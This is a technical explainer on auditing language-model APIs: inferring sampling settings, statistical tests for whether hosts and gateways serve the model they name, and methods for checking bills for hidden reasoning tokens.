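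On Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, a few thousand tokens were enough to distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. On the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score could distinguish them only when the auditor's hardware and software matched the provider's. The test requires a provider that lets customers set the seed or reveals it.

An auditor can test a claimed setting without estimating it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to do this. The auditor generates many responses to each prompt on a local copy of the model at the claimed settings, then ranks the endpoint's response among them by how unusual its tokens are. If the endpoint matches the copy, every rank is equally likely. A wrong temperature or a wrong model can make some ranks more likely than others, so a failed test doesn't identify the cause.

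### The identification problem

An auditor cannot confirm a vendor's claim that a closed model runs at temperature 1 from samples alone. As the earlier example of a sharper model showed, scores z at temperature T give the same probabilities as scores z/T at temperature 1. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More data does not help, because both explanations predict the same data.

A temperature estimated from a text describes the text relative to a reference model, and may not match any sampler's setting. Mikhaylovskiy applied his method to human writing, which was not sampled from a model, and got average temperatures of about 1.06 for Wikipedia articles, 1.10 for jokes and 0.92 for Python code. The single "effective temperature" that *API-TAIL* fits to an endpoint's responses also reflects the effects of repetition penalties and system prompts.

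It is even possible to lower the effective temperature without access to the sampler. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes a method that draws several samples and keeps the result only if they all agree. With two samples, the chance of each answer is squared and then rescaled, which is what a temperature of 0.5 does. In the three-city example, Paris would rise from 0.665 to

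0.665²/(0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090²) = 0.867

This is the same probability as at temperature 0.5, although the sampler ran at temperature 1 throughout. A service that applied this rule to one-token answers could truthfully say that its sampler used temperature 1.

A dishonest host can exploit the problem even when the weights are public. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with a version of Llama 3.1 8B compressed to four bits per weight. They adjusted its temperature until its tokens were, on average, as probable under the original model as the original model's own tokens. Tests based on that average then did little better than chance. The seed-based test still detected the change because it checked individual tokens.

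Asking the model for its temperature doesn't help. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Gemini Pro 1.0 was asked at its default temperature of 1.0 and replied that it had no specific sampling temperature. At a low temperature, it replied that it had no direct access to its own parameters.

### What an auditor can still test

If customers can set the temperature, the auditor can check whether changing it has the right relative effect. Halving the temperature should double every log-ratio, whatever the model's scores are. For example, if the two most common answers have a log-ratio of 0.693 at a requested temperature of 1, they should have a log-ratio of 1.386 at 0.5. This check doesn't need a reference model, but it can't establish the absolute temperature, because the log-ratio would still double if the vendor secretly multiplied every requested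 temperature by 0.8.

Raising the temperature can help show whether a token is missing because of top-k sampling or because it is merely unlikely. A higher temperature makes rare tokens more common but doesn't change how tokens rank by probability, so a token outside the top k still never appears. If a prompt with many plausible answers produces exactly 20 different tokens at temperature 1 and the same 20 at temperature 2, top-k sampling is a good explanation.

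An auditor can also test whether an endpoint stays the same over time by repeating the same prompts weeks apart. This test requires no reference model and works even if the vendor doesn't accept any sampling settings. If only the temperature changed, all the log-ratios should change by the same factor. In the four-token example, if the temperature fell from 1 to 0.8, the log-ratio of the first two tokens would rise from 0.693 to 0.866, and that of the first and third from 1.897 to 2.371, both by a quarter. If the factors clearly differ, a temperature change alone cannot explain the result. Even if they are the same, the vendor may have changed the model in a way that rescales its scores.

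Where an API returns log-probabilities, the auditor can compare them with how often each token appears. A mismatch can be innocent. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that OpenAI's API and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, typically calculate log-probabilities at temperature 1 whatever the sampling temperature. For example, an endpoint might return log-probabilities of -0.51 and -1.20 for two tokens, which correspond to probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, but produce the tokens in a ratio of four to one rather than two to one. This is expected if the customer requested a temperature of 0.5, but it is a discrepancy if the customer requested 1.

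Auditors can still check whether the reported probabilities agree with the sampling on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna at effort "none". A match would not rule out an extra scaling step before the API calculates the log-probabilities, because that step would change both the reported figures and the answers.

### Why hidden reasoning breaks the formula

All these token-ratio tests assume that repeated answers come from the same set of scores. With hidden reasoning, the probability of an answer a is instead an average over the possible reasoning texts r:

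P(a) = sum over r of P(r) × P(a | r)

Suppose a model always produces one of two reasoning texts, each half the time. At temperature 1, it answers Paris with probability 0.9 after the first text and 0.3 after the second, and otherwise answers Lyon, so Paris makes up 60 per cent of the visible answers. At temperature 0.5, the probability of Paris rises to 0.988 after the first text but falls to 0.155 after the second, where Lyon was already more likely. If the two texts remain equally likely, Paris makes up 57 per cent of the visible answers.

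The lower temperature has made the most common visible answer less common. The ratio formula would give a temperature of ln(0.60/0.40)/ln(0.571/0.429), or about 1.4, when the true temperature is 0.5. In a real model, the temperature would also change how often each reasoning text appears, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

Truncation estimates fail for a similar reason. A sampler with k = 1 always picks the most likely token, but if the reasoning still varies randomly, it can lead to different answers. An auditor who counted those answers would overestimate k. Ippolito and colleagues warn of the same effect when a service sends requests at random to servers that run different models. If each of five such servers always picked its most likely token, the customer could see five different answers and conclude that k was 5.

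If a host returns the full reasoning of an open-weight model, the auditor can estimate the sampling settings by scoring every token given the text before it, as in Mikhaylovskiy's method. If the host hides the reasoning, the auditor can run the reference model, including its reasoning, many times at each candidate temperature and see which set of answers best matches the endpoint's. This takes much more computation, and several temperatures may produce similar answers. The auditor can't use either approach for a closed reasoning model, but can still compare the model's answers from month to month. A difference could come from the sampler, the effort setting or the model itself.

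## Testing whether the model served is the model named

Estimating a sampling setting with a reference model works only if the endpoint runs the model it names. A host can profit by charging for a large model and answering some requests with a cheaper one. An auditor can check for this by sending the same prompts to the endpoint and the reference model, then using a two-sample test to judge whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from one source.

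For an open-weight model, the best reference is a copy that the auditor runs from the published weights. For a closed model, the only reference is the vendor's own endpoint, which is enough to test a gateway but not the vendor. If the vendor replaced the model on that endpoint, the reference would change too, and the auditor could detect the change only by comparing new answers with ones saved before it.

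### Comparing whole answers

Counting how often each answer appears doesn't work for long answers, because even the same model rarely writes the same 50 tokens twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured how similar the answers are instead. Their test uses a string kernel, k, which counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. From this it calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

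MMD = E[k(a, a')] + E[k(b, b')] - 2 × E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a' are two answers from the reference, b and b' are two from the endpoint, and E is the average over many pairs. If the two sources are the same, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from the same source, so the terms cancel.

For one-token answers, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the three-city example, with the reference at temperature 1 and the endpoint at 0.5, it is

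(0.665 - 0.867)² + (0.245 - 0.117)² + (0.090 - 0.016)² = 0.063

For longer answers, the test adds up the squared differences at every position, so it misses differences in how tokens combine. Suppose one endpoint writes "red wine" half the time and "white bread" the other half, while another writes "red bread" and "white wine" equally often. The MMD between them is zero. Some kernels catch every difference, but they need many more samples.

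Two samples from the same model will differ somewhat by chance. To find out how much, the auditor can repeatedly draw two samples from the reference and calculate the MMD between them. The test flags the endpoint if the MMD between its sample and one from the reference is larger than, say, 95 per cent of these values.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against models altered by adding watermarks or storing weights at lower precision. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from the 32-bit originals. It detected most swaps between different models every time, but detected swaps between some models in Meta's Llama family only about three times in four.

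In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both. The test flagged 11 endpoints, and no audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

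That distance doesn't prove that Perplexity swapped the model. Its answers looked less varied than the reference's, which a lower temperature or truncation could also explain. A flagged provider doesn't necessarily give worse answers either. Differences in MMD explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy gaps on a set of programming problems. Together.ai passed every test, although it disclosed that it compressed its models. The paper declares that Liang co-founded the company.

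### Ranking one answer per prompt

Sending the same prompt ten times could also alert a host that someone is testing it. The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues avoids this by sending each prompt to the endpoint only once.

1. Take 100 prompts like those ordinary users send. Send each once to the endpoint and run it 100 times on the local copy, with the same sampling settings.
2. Score every response. For each token, find its place in the reference model's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. Average the logarithms of these places over the response. A response made up entirely of first choices scores 0.
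3. For each prompt, calculate r = (L + U × S)/100. L is the number of local responses that score lower than the endpoint's, S is the number that score the same, and U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 30 score lower and none ties, r is 0.30.
4. Sort the n values of r from lowest to highest and measure how far they are from evenly spaced:

w² = 1/(12n) + sum over i of ((2i - 1)/(2n) - r_i)²

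5. Flag the endpoint if an honest one would produce a w² this large less than 5 per cent of the time.

The cut-off is about 0.46. If an endpoint secretly ran at a lower temperature and its ranks were spread evenly over the lower half of the range, w² would be about 8.3.

Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that substituted from none to all of their responses, and averaged each test's power over these rates. For 4-bit versions of three small models, their test's average power was between 0.39 and 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for MMD. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions. Both were limited to 100 requests, less than half the number of answers Gao and colleagues used for the power figure above.

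### Why an honest host can fail

Both tests compare the endpoint with particular configurations of the model, and an honest host may use a different one. Many hosts store the weights at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run but slightly changes its scores. Some add a default system prompt, and others apply a presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared. At temperature 1, a penalty of 1.5 cuts a repeated token's odds to about 22 per cent of what they would otherwise be.

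In each case the host runs the named model but with different output probabilities, so a test with enough requests will flag it. Whether that is a false alarm depends on what the host advertises. The flag is correct if the host advertises 16-bit weights and serves 4-bit ones, but it may be a false alarm if the host advertises only the model's name.

Small technical differences can affect the results. Zhu and colleagues compared copies of the same models on two types of GPU. The rank-based test flagged them in 6 to 9 per cent of trials and the MMD test in 8 to 14 per cent, against a target of 5 per cent for both. The MMD test also flagged a Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in every trial. The host was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Restoring the space reduced the rate to 21 per cent.

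### Allowing for honest variation

*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, addresses this problem by treating a range of configurations as honest. It distinguishes them from partial substitution by how likely the responses are under the claimed model. Changing the temperature or a penalty makes all the responses somewhat more or less likely, while occasionally substituting another model adds a few that remain unlikely at any temperature.

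The auditor sends 200 different prompts once each and runs the returned text through a local copy of the claimed model. For each token, the local copy gives three numbers at temperature T. The surprisal, s, is minus the logarithm of the token's probability. H is the average surprisal the model would expect at that position, and v is the variance of the surprisal there. The score of a whole response is

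z(T) = (sum of (s - H)) / sqrt(sum of v)

where both sums run over the tokens in the response. A z near zero means that the response is about as surprising as the model's own text.

Suppose a response consists of 30 independent draws from the three-city probabilities at temperature 1. Each draw has an expected surprisal of 0.83 and a variance of 0.42. A response with 20 draws of Paris, 7 of Lyon and 3 of Nice has a z of about 0.1. One with 12 of Paris, 10 of Lyon and 8 of Nice has a z of about 3.7, so the claimed model is unlikely to have written it at that temperature.

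The auditor doesn't know the host's temperature, so the method tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the 200 z scores closest to zero. After this alignment step, it counts how many responses still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if the count exceeds a threshold.

If honest scores followed a normal distribution, an average of about 0.27 responses in an audit of 200 would score above 3. Penalties and system prompts raise that number, so the researchers set the threshold by experiment. They ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 configurations, varying the temperature, truncation, penalties, system prompt and precision. For each configuration, they simulated 2,000 honest audits, counted the responses that scored above 3 in each, and found the count that only 5 per cent of the audits exceeded. The threshold is the highest of these counts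 across the configurations, between 5 and 8 responses depending on the model and the length of the answers.

The alignment step is similar to Mikhaylovskiy's temperature estimate, but it gives every response equal weight. The two approaches chose almost the same temperatures, but with the likelihood-based estimate, honest penalties left more responses above 3. On long Qwen answers, the threshold rose from 5 to 10 and power fell from 0.69 to 0.06. The method also needs the full list of token probabilities. Some APIs return at most the top 20, and using only those reduced power on the long Qwen answers from 0.69 to 0.08.

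### What the aligned test catches and misses

The researchers tested 26 endpoints that they classed as plain and honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. Some tests used answers of up to 30 tokens at a requested temperature of 0.5, and others used answers of up to 400 tokens with each host's default sampling. No endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 0.069. The researchers based their classification on the hosts' documentation and the temperature probe described earlier, so an endpoint they classed as honest could still have secretly substituted a few responses.

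To measure power, they replaced some of the claimed model's responses with ones from another model's API. The table gives the power at 200 requests when 10 per cent of the responses came from the substitute.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from a third-party host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
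| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The other three all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. Doubling the number of requests raised the power on short answers to 0.62 and 0.71, but did not raise it on long answers from the developer's platform. Even when those made up a quarter of the responses, the power was only 0.07. It was much higher for long answers from the same model on a third-party host, so how a host serves a substitute can matter as much as which model it is.

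The experiments replaced at most 25 per cent of responses. If a host replaced every response, the alignment step might remove part of the difference, and the published results do not show how much.

The choice of honest configurations also matters. An earlier study by the same team found that the Qwen developer's own endpoint applied a presence penalty of about 1.5, a setting that hosts usually don't document. In audits with short answers, the test falsely flagged this endpoint 26.9 per cent of the time when the honest configurations left out penalties, and 3.5 per cent of the time when they included them. An auditor who didn't know about such penalties could have accused the developer of not serving its own model.

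The 26 endpoints also exclude ten that the researchers set aside as unusual because they used 4-bit weights, added a system prompt or ignored the temperature setting. The test flagged a Qwen endpoint with a documented system prompt in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. It flagged the six unusual Gemma endpoints in 2 to 53 per cent of audits with long answers. The low false-alarm rates therefore don't apply to every host that runs the right model.

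### Why the earlier tests found nothing

*API-TAIL* reports that both earlier tests had zero power against 10 per cent substitution on short answers, which seems to contradict the papers that introduced them. The low substitution rate partly explains the discrepancy. The MMD is a squared distance, so replacing a tenth of the responses produces only a hundredth of the MMD of a complete swap.

The other part is the wider range of honest behaviour. Suppose the three-city endpoint sends a tenth of its requests to a model that always answers "Marseille". Its MMD from the reference would be about 0.015. An honest host running at temperature 0.5 would have an MMD of 0.063, so a threshold high enough to pass this host would also pass the endpoint that substitutes another model. The aligned test has an advantage here because the claimed model gives "Marseille" a very low probability at any plausible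 temperature.

The comparison was not entirely equal, because the MMD test had two answers per prompt instead of the ten its designers used. But in a separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt, the test's power was still zero at substitution rates up to 25 per cent.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ran the MMD test without the wider threshold. They gave honest endpoints different system prompts, temperatures and background documents, then compared them with a fixed reference. The test caught all 60 substitutions but also flagged 29 of the 30 honest set-ups. It can detect large differences, but it doesn't distinguish substitutions from honest changes in set-up. Each of these papers also found its own method best overall, so an independent comparison under shared conditions would be valuable.

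### Measuring the size of a difference

An auditor may want to know how far an endpoint is from the reference, not just whether it differs. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured this distance for six third-party services hosting DeepSeek models, using DeepSeek's own API, which returns log-probabilities, as the reference. The tested services only had to return text.

They sent each service 600 requests in total, drawn from 12 fixed prompts, and asked for one token per answer. For each prompt, they sorted the answers into categories and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of q × ln(q/p) over the categories, where q is a category's share of the service's answers and p is its probability in the reference. Random variation makes this figure positive even for a perfect match, so they subtracted the amount expected by chance. They averaged the results over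 the prompts and called this the average fidelity loss.

DeepSeek's own API scored -0.0007 against itself, which is consistent with no difference. The six third-party services scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and the test rejected all six even after a correction for multiple tests. Changing the temperature from 1 to 0.5 in the three-city example gives a divergence of 0.116. A score near 0.12 could therefore come from a sampling setting rather than another model, and the test can't identify the cause.

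In the control, DeepSeek's API passed when compared with itself, but this doesn't show how an honest host with different software would score. The six rejections are therefore good evidence that the services answered these prompts differently from DeepSeek's API, but not good evidence that they served the wrong model.

The researchers used a second measure to find occasional large departures that an average might hide. They generated 20 responses of 500 tokens from each service and calculated how far each response's average surprisal was from the value expected under the reference. StreamLake had the smallest median departure but the second-largest maximum. DigitalOcean had the largest median and the largest maximum. This could mean that some services send requests to several differently configured machines, although 20 responses are too few to estimate how often that happens.

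The practical effects are unclear. Neither measure had much association with accuracy on difficult science questions. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, DigitalOcean's success rate fell from 82.6 per cent on the quarter of tasks with the least model use to 13.6 per cent on the quarter with the most. But tasks that require more model use may be harder, and the benchmark and the fidelity tests took place at different times.

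### Testing gateways to closed models

With a closed model, the auditor can't calculate the probability of an endpoint's answer. Fang and colleagues' method, first published in May 2026, uses obscure facts instead. Models tend to agree on well-known facts and to guess inconsistently about very obscure ones. Between these extremes, one model answers some questions the same way every time, sometimes wrongly, while other models answer them differently.

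The auditor prompts the vendor's endpoint to generate such questions, such as what the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane is. They then repeat each question with different prompts or temperatures and keep the questions with stable answers. The answers needn't be correct, because the test measures agreement with the reference. Finally, the auditor puts the questions to the vendor's endpoint again to measure how often its answers differ from its earlier ones.

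For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers kept 224 questions, and the endpoint's own answers disagreed on 1.3 per cent of them, or about three. To be cautious, they assume the true rate is the upper limit of a one-sided 99 per cent confidence interval, about 4.4 per cent here. At that rate, 16 or more disagreements in 224 would occur less than 5 per cent of the time, so the test flags a gateway that reaches 16.

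In tests on 16 models from eight families, the method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement model was in the same price class or a cheaper one. It raised no false alarms in 16 honest controls or in another 28 in September 2026. If these 44 controls were independent, the results would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6.6 per cent. The method also made no errors on the 30 honest set-ups and 60 substitutions described above.

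This robustness reduces sensitivity when a gateway sends only some requests to a substitute model. In simulations, two rounds of questions reached 95 per cent power only when the substitute handled at least 15 to 55 per cent of requests, depending on the pair of models. The aligned likelihood test often detects substitution of 10 per cent of requests, but it requires the model's weights.

Fang and colleagues then tested 28 endpoints on six gateways and flagged seven, six of which were labelled as Claude models. If all 28 endpoints served the models they named and the tests were independent, seven or more flags would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such audits. On one gateway, answers from the endpoint labelled Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the reference on 47.9 per cent of questions, compared with 4.3 per cent when the reference was tested against itself.

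Seven gateways sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the test flagged five of the cheaper versions but only one of the more expensive ones. If gateways substituted cheaper models at the low price, that would explain the pattern, but the researchers treat the flags as grounds for further investigation rather than proof.

### Match rates and bills on ten gateways

In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models a set of mathematics, science, geography and news questions through the vendors' own APIs. They trained a classifier for each model to recognise its responses from features such as accuracy, length and the number of reasoning steps. They then applied the classifiers to ten commercial gateways, which they did not name.

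The classifier recognised 98 per cent of responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o endpoint. On the gateways, the share ranged from 47 to 95 per cent. For GPT-5, it was 97 per cent on the official API but only 13 per cent on one gateway. A share that low is hard to reconcile with an unmodified GPT-5. Moderately low shares are harder to interpret, because the researchers trained the classifiers only on official endpoints, and a gateway's system prompt could change the length or structure of the answers even if the model is the same.

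Researchers also held 25-turn conversations to see whether the models remembered details from earlier turns. The official GPT-4o endpoint recalled them in all five runs. On one gateway, the model offered as GPT-4o passed only one or two of five checks at the end of the conversation. The gateway may have switched models, or it may have dropped part of the conversation to save tokens.

To check billing, the researchers multiplied each gateway's reported token counts by its published prices. Eight of the ten gateways charged the expected amount for GPT-4o. One charged 7.6 per cent too much and another 62.8 per cent, or $11.09 instead of $6.81. They also found overcharges for other models, including some of 9.9, 15.0 and 15.5 per cent. Because this calculation uses the gateway's own token counts, it would miss a gateway that inflated them.

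Correct billing is also no evidence that a gateway served the model it named. The gateway with the lowest match rate for GPT-4o charged exactly what its published prices implied.

### Testing many endpoints at once

Suppose that all 26 endpoints in the aligned-test study are honest and that each test has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The expected number of false accusations is

26 × 0.05 = 1.3

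If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 - 0.95^26 = 0.74

A league table of hosts with one or two flags could therefore consist entirely of honest companies.

The simplest solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 26 endpoints, each test would use a threshold of 0.05/26, or about 0.19 per cent, which keeps the chance of making even one false accusation at or below 5 per cent. The Holm correction, which Wu and colleagues used, gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict after the first rejection.

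A stricter test misses more real differences. In the three-city example with 100 requests, the auditor would have to raise the threshold from 75 answers of "Paris" to 81. The chance of detecting a temperature of 0.5 would then fall only slightly, from more than 99 per cent to about 96 per cent, but the chance of detecting a temperature of 0.9 would fall from about 14 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

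The auditor could also retest each flagged endpoint with new requests and accuse only those that fail twice. If the tests are independent and each has a 5 per cent false-positive rate, the expected number of false accusations among 26 honest endpoints falls from 1.3 to 0.065. Retesting doesn't help an honest host whose default system prompt causes the failure, because the endpoint will probably fail again. The tests also aren't independent if they share a faulty reference, which could make all 26 endpoints fail together.

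The aligned test's false-alarm rate was well below 5 per cent on most of the actual endpoints. The rates that *API-TAIL* lists for the 26 endpoints add up to an expected 0.08 false accusations per round of short-answer audits, and about the same for long answers. The test's threshold has to accommodate the most unusual configuration in the honest pool, so ordinary hosts rarely trigger a false alarm. This leniency also makes it harder to detect a host that occasionally substitutes the model's previous release.

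## Testing whether hidden reasoning takes place and how much is billed

An auditor can check part of a bill by counting tokens locally and comparing the total with the reported one, as Lin and colleagues did when they audited gateways. This doesn't work for hidden reasoning, because the auditor has no text to count.

A vendor may claim that the model generated the hidden reasoning before answering, that the reasoning contained a stated number of tokens, and that the summary shown to the customer represents it. Any of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a vendor may bill for more tokens than the model generated even if the model reasoned as advertised, and a correct bill is no evidence that the summary is accurate.

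### Signs that a model reasons before answering

The vendor writes the usage record, so a positive reasoning-token count there is not independent evidence that hidden reasoning took place. A count of zero does not necessarily mean something is wrong, since a model that adapts its effort to the task may answer an easy question directly. A much higher count than usual may only mean that the customer's software changed modes. On GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, for example, OpenAI offers a "pro" mode, separate from the effort setting, in which the model does more work on each answer and OpenAI bills the customer for all of it.

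The auditor can independently measure the delay before the first visible token. A model that generates 4,000 tokens before answering should take longer to start than one that answers at once. However, busy servers, slow networks and gateways that hold back text until the response is complete also cause delays. Lin and colleagues timed repeated requests to gateways and warn that a change in delay is difficult to attribute to any single cause. A short delay doesn't prove that reasoning is off either, because some OpenAI models can write visible text before they reason and between stretches of reasoning. OpenAI suggests that customers who want to see text sooner request a short preamble.

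Comparing the delay with the reported count is more informative. Suppose that visible text arrives at 80 tokens per second and the vendor reports 4,000 reasoning tokens. At that speed, the reasoning should take 50 seconds. If the first visible token arrives after five seconds, and all the reasoning came before it, the model must have generated at least 800 hidden tokens per second. The difference in speed may have a legitimate explanation, such as parallel reasoning or a gateway that slows down the visible text. A dishonest vendor could pass this check by waiting before it sends the answer.

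The auditor can also test for hidden reasoning by asking a hard question with a one-word answer and capping the output at 300 tokens. A model that answers directly needs only a few tokens, so a response that reaches the cap without any visible text suggests hidden reasoning. Hidden formatting tokens also count towards OpenAI's cap, but they are unlikely to fill it. A content filter can also cut a response short, but OpenAI's API gives a different reason in that case, so the auditor should record the reason the response stopped. If the answer appears, the question may have been too easy, or the vendor may not count reasoning towards the cap, as Akimitsu found with Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent.

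The last sign is accuracy on problems that take many steps, which models usually solve more reliably when they can write out the intermediate results. The auditor can generate new arithmetic problems, ask for only the final answer, and send them in shuffled order with reasoning off and at high effort. If the model solves 40 of 100 problems with reasoning off and 90 of 100 at high effort, the difference is 0.50, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.39 to 0.61, so the setting clearly changes something. The cause could still be something other than reasoning, such as the service sending high-effort requests to a stronger model. A model could also score highly with reasoning off without any hidden reasoning, because a capable model may solve short problems directly or remember published ones from its training data.

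A dishonest vendor could easily fake the count, the delay and the cap status. High accuracy on new problems is harder to fake, because some system has to do the work. It shows that the work took place, but not how many tokens it used.

### What an overcount would cost

Suppose that a response contains 300 visible tokens and 4,000 reasoning tokens, and that the vendor charges $20 per million output tokens. The output costs

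(300 + 4,000) × $20/1,000,000 = $0.086

If the vendor overcounts the reasoning tokens by 20 per cent, it bills for 800 tokens that the model never generated, and the customer can't tell this from the answer. The overcount adds $0.016 to the response, or $16,000 for a million such responses, which makes the bill about 19 per cent too high.

The proportions in this example are realistic. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an OpenAI response from June 2025 in which o4-mini used 2,950 output tokens to solve a word problem, and 2,624 of them were reasoning tokens. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 25 to 46 reasoning tokens per answer token for four OpenAI models of the time. At those ratios, at least 96 per cent of the output customers pay for is hidden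 from them.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, a position paper, calls for audits of charges for hidden reasoning and describes several ways a vendor could inflate them. The vendor could report more tokens than the model generated, pad the reasoning with filler, or secretly instruct the model to reason at greater length. In the last case the reported count would be correct, so a token audit would find no error even though the customer may not have needed all those tokens.

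The count also varies between runs of the same prompt, as it did in Akimitsu's test of DeepSeek R1, so a single high count is weak evidence of overbilling.

Averages are more useful if the auditor has a trusted endpoint or a local copy of the model for comparison. Suppose that the honest counts for a prompt have a standard deviation of half their mean. To detect a 20 per cent overcount four times out of five, the auditor would need about 120 requests to each endpoint:

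(0.5² + 0.6²) × (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.2² = 120

The 0.6 is there because an overcount of 20 per cent also increases the spread by 20 per cent. A clear difference would still have innocent explanations, since a system prompt or a different temperature can make the reasoning longer. If only the vendor under test runs the model, there is no independent average to compare with.

### CoIn: committing to hidden text

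*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by the same group as the position paper, proposes a way to check the count without publishing the reasoning. The vendor commits to the hidden text in a form that it cannot later change, and a trusted auditor then inspects small samples of it.

1. The vendor divides the reasoning into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It uses a model chosen by the auditor to calculate an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, for each token and each block. A token's fingerprint consists of its own embedding and that of its block.
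2. The vendor applies a hash function to each fingerprint. This produces a short code that would change if the fingerprint changed. The vendor then hashes the codes in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single code, the root, remains. It sends the root to the auditor.
3. The customer, suspecting an overcharge, picks some blocks and a tenth of the tokens in each. The vendor supplies their fingerprints and the neighbouring codes needed to recalculate the root. If the result matches the original root, those tokens were part of the commitment.
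4. Two small neural networks score how well the sampled tokens fit their block and how relevant the block is to the answer. A verifier combines the scores and accepts or rejects the response. After a rejection, the customer can pick another block, and the auditor flags the vendor only if no round passes.

With four tokens whose codes are h1, h2, h3 and h4, the root is the hash of two intermediate codes, one made from h1 and h2 and the other from h3 and h4. To prove that the third token is in the tree, the vendor supplies that token's fingerprint along with h4 and the intermediate code for the first two tokens. A tree for 4,000 reasoning tokens is padded to 4,096 places at the bottom, so checking each token requires only 12 neighbouring codes.

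The tree stops a vendor from committing to 4,000 tokens and then billing for 4,800. The vendor could still add 800 irrelevant tokens before building the tree, so the method also scores relevance.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on medical, programming, mathematical and general problems by adding fabricated tokens to DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The better of two verifiers detected an average of 94.7 per cent of the inflated responses when there were three fabricated tokens for every real one, an extreme case in which the customer would pay for four times the actual reasoning. When the vendor fabricated only 10 per cent of the tokens, the detection rate was 40.1 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that the method is weak against small overcounts, but point out that these are less profitable. In the example above, an overcount of 20 per cent would still cost a large customer $16,000 per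 million responses.

Honest vendors can also fail individual checks. The network that compares blocks with answers wrongly rejected about 12 per cent of genuine blocks, and the one that compares tokens with their blocks wrongly rejected about 17 per cent. Allowing further rounds reduces the risk of a false accusation, but each round reveals more of the reasoning. With 256-token blocks and the simpler verifier, an honest vendor revealed the embeddings of 38 per cent of its blocks on average. In a test on 100 mathematical problems, another language model used the revealed material to reconstruct the general meaning of hidden passages, though not their wording. A vendor that hides its reasoning to protect trade secrets might object to revealing this much.

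A customer cannot use CoIn without the vendor's cooperation, because the vendor has to calculate the fingerprints, build the tree for each response and answer the auditor's requests.

### Predicting how long the reasoning should be

Wang and colleagues, whose method dates from August 2025, estimate the reasoning length from the question and the answer. The vendor first supplies a set of questions with their answers, reasoning and true token counts. The auditor trains a small language model to predict the counts, with separate adjustments for different subjects. During training, a prediction earns a reward of

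max(0, 1 - |predicted count - true count|/true count)

A prediction of 3,000 tokens for a true count of 4,000 scores 0.75. When a customer later submits a question and answer, the auditor predicts the token count and flags the bill if the reported count is too far from the prediction.

The table gives the results for one of the four small models they trained, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Subject | Predictions within 33% of the true count | Average error per response | Error in the total |
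|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 36.5% | 6.7% |
| Programming | 58.4% | 48.5% | 7.8% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 33.6% | 16.7% |

Across all four models, the average error per response ranged from about 18 to 57 per cent, which is too large to detect a 20 per cent overcount from one response. Even if a prediction of 4,000 tokens were exactly right, an auditor who allowed a 33 per cent margin would accept any count up to 5,320.

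Totals are more promising, because predictions that are too high partly cancel those that are too low. An overcount of 20 per cent would stand out in mathematics, where the predictor's error is 6.7 per cent, but would be hard to distinguish from its error of 16.7 per cent in medicine. Collecting more bills wouldn't solve this if the predictions are consistently too high or too low.

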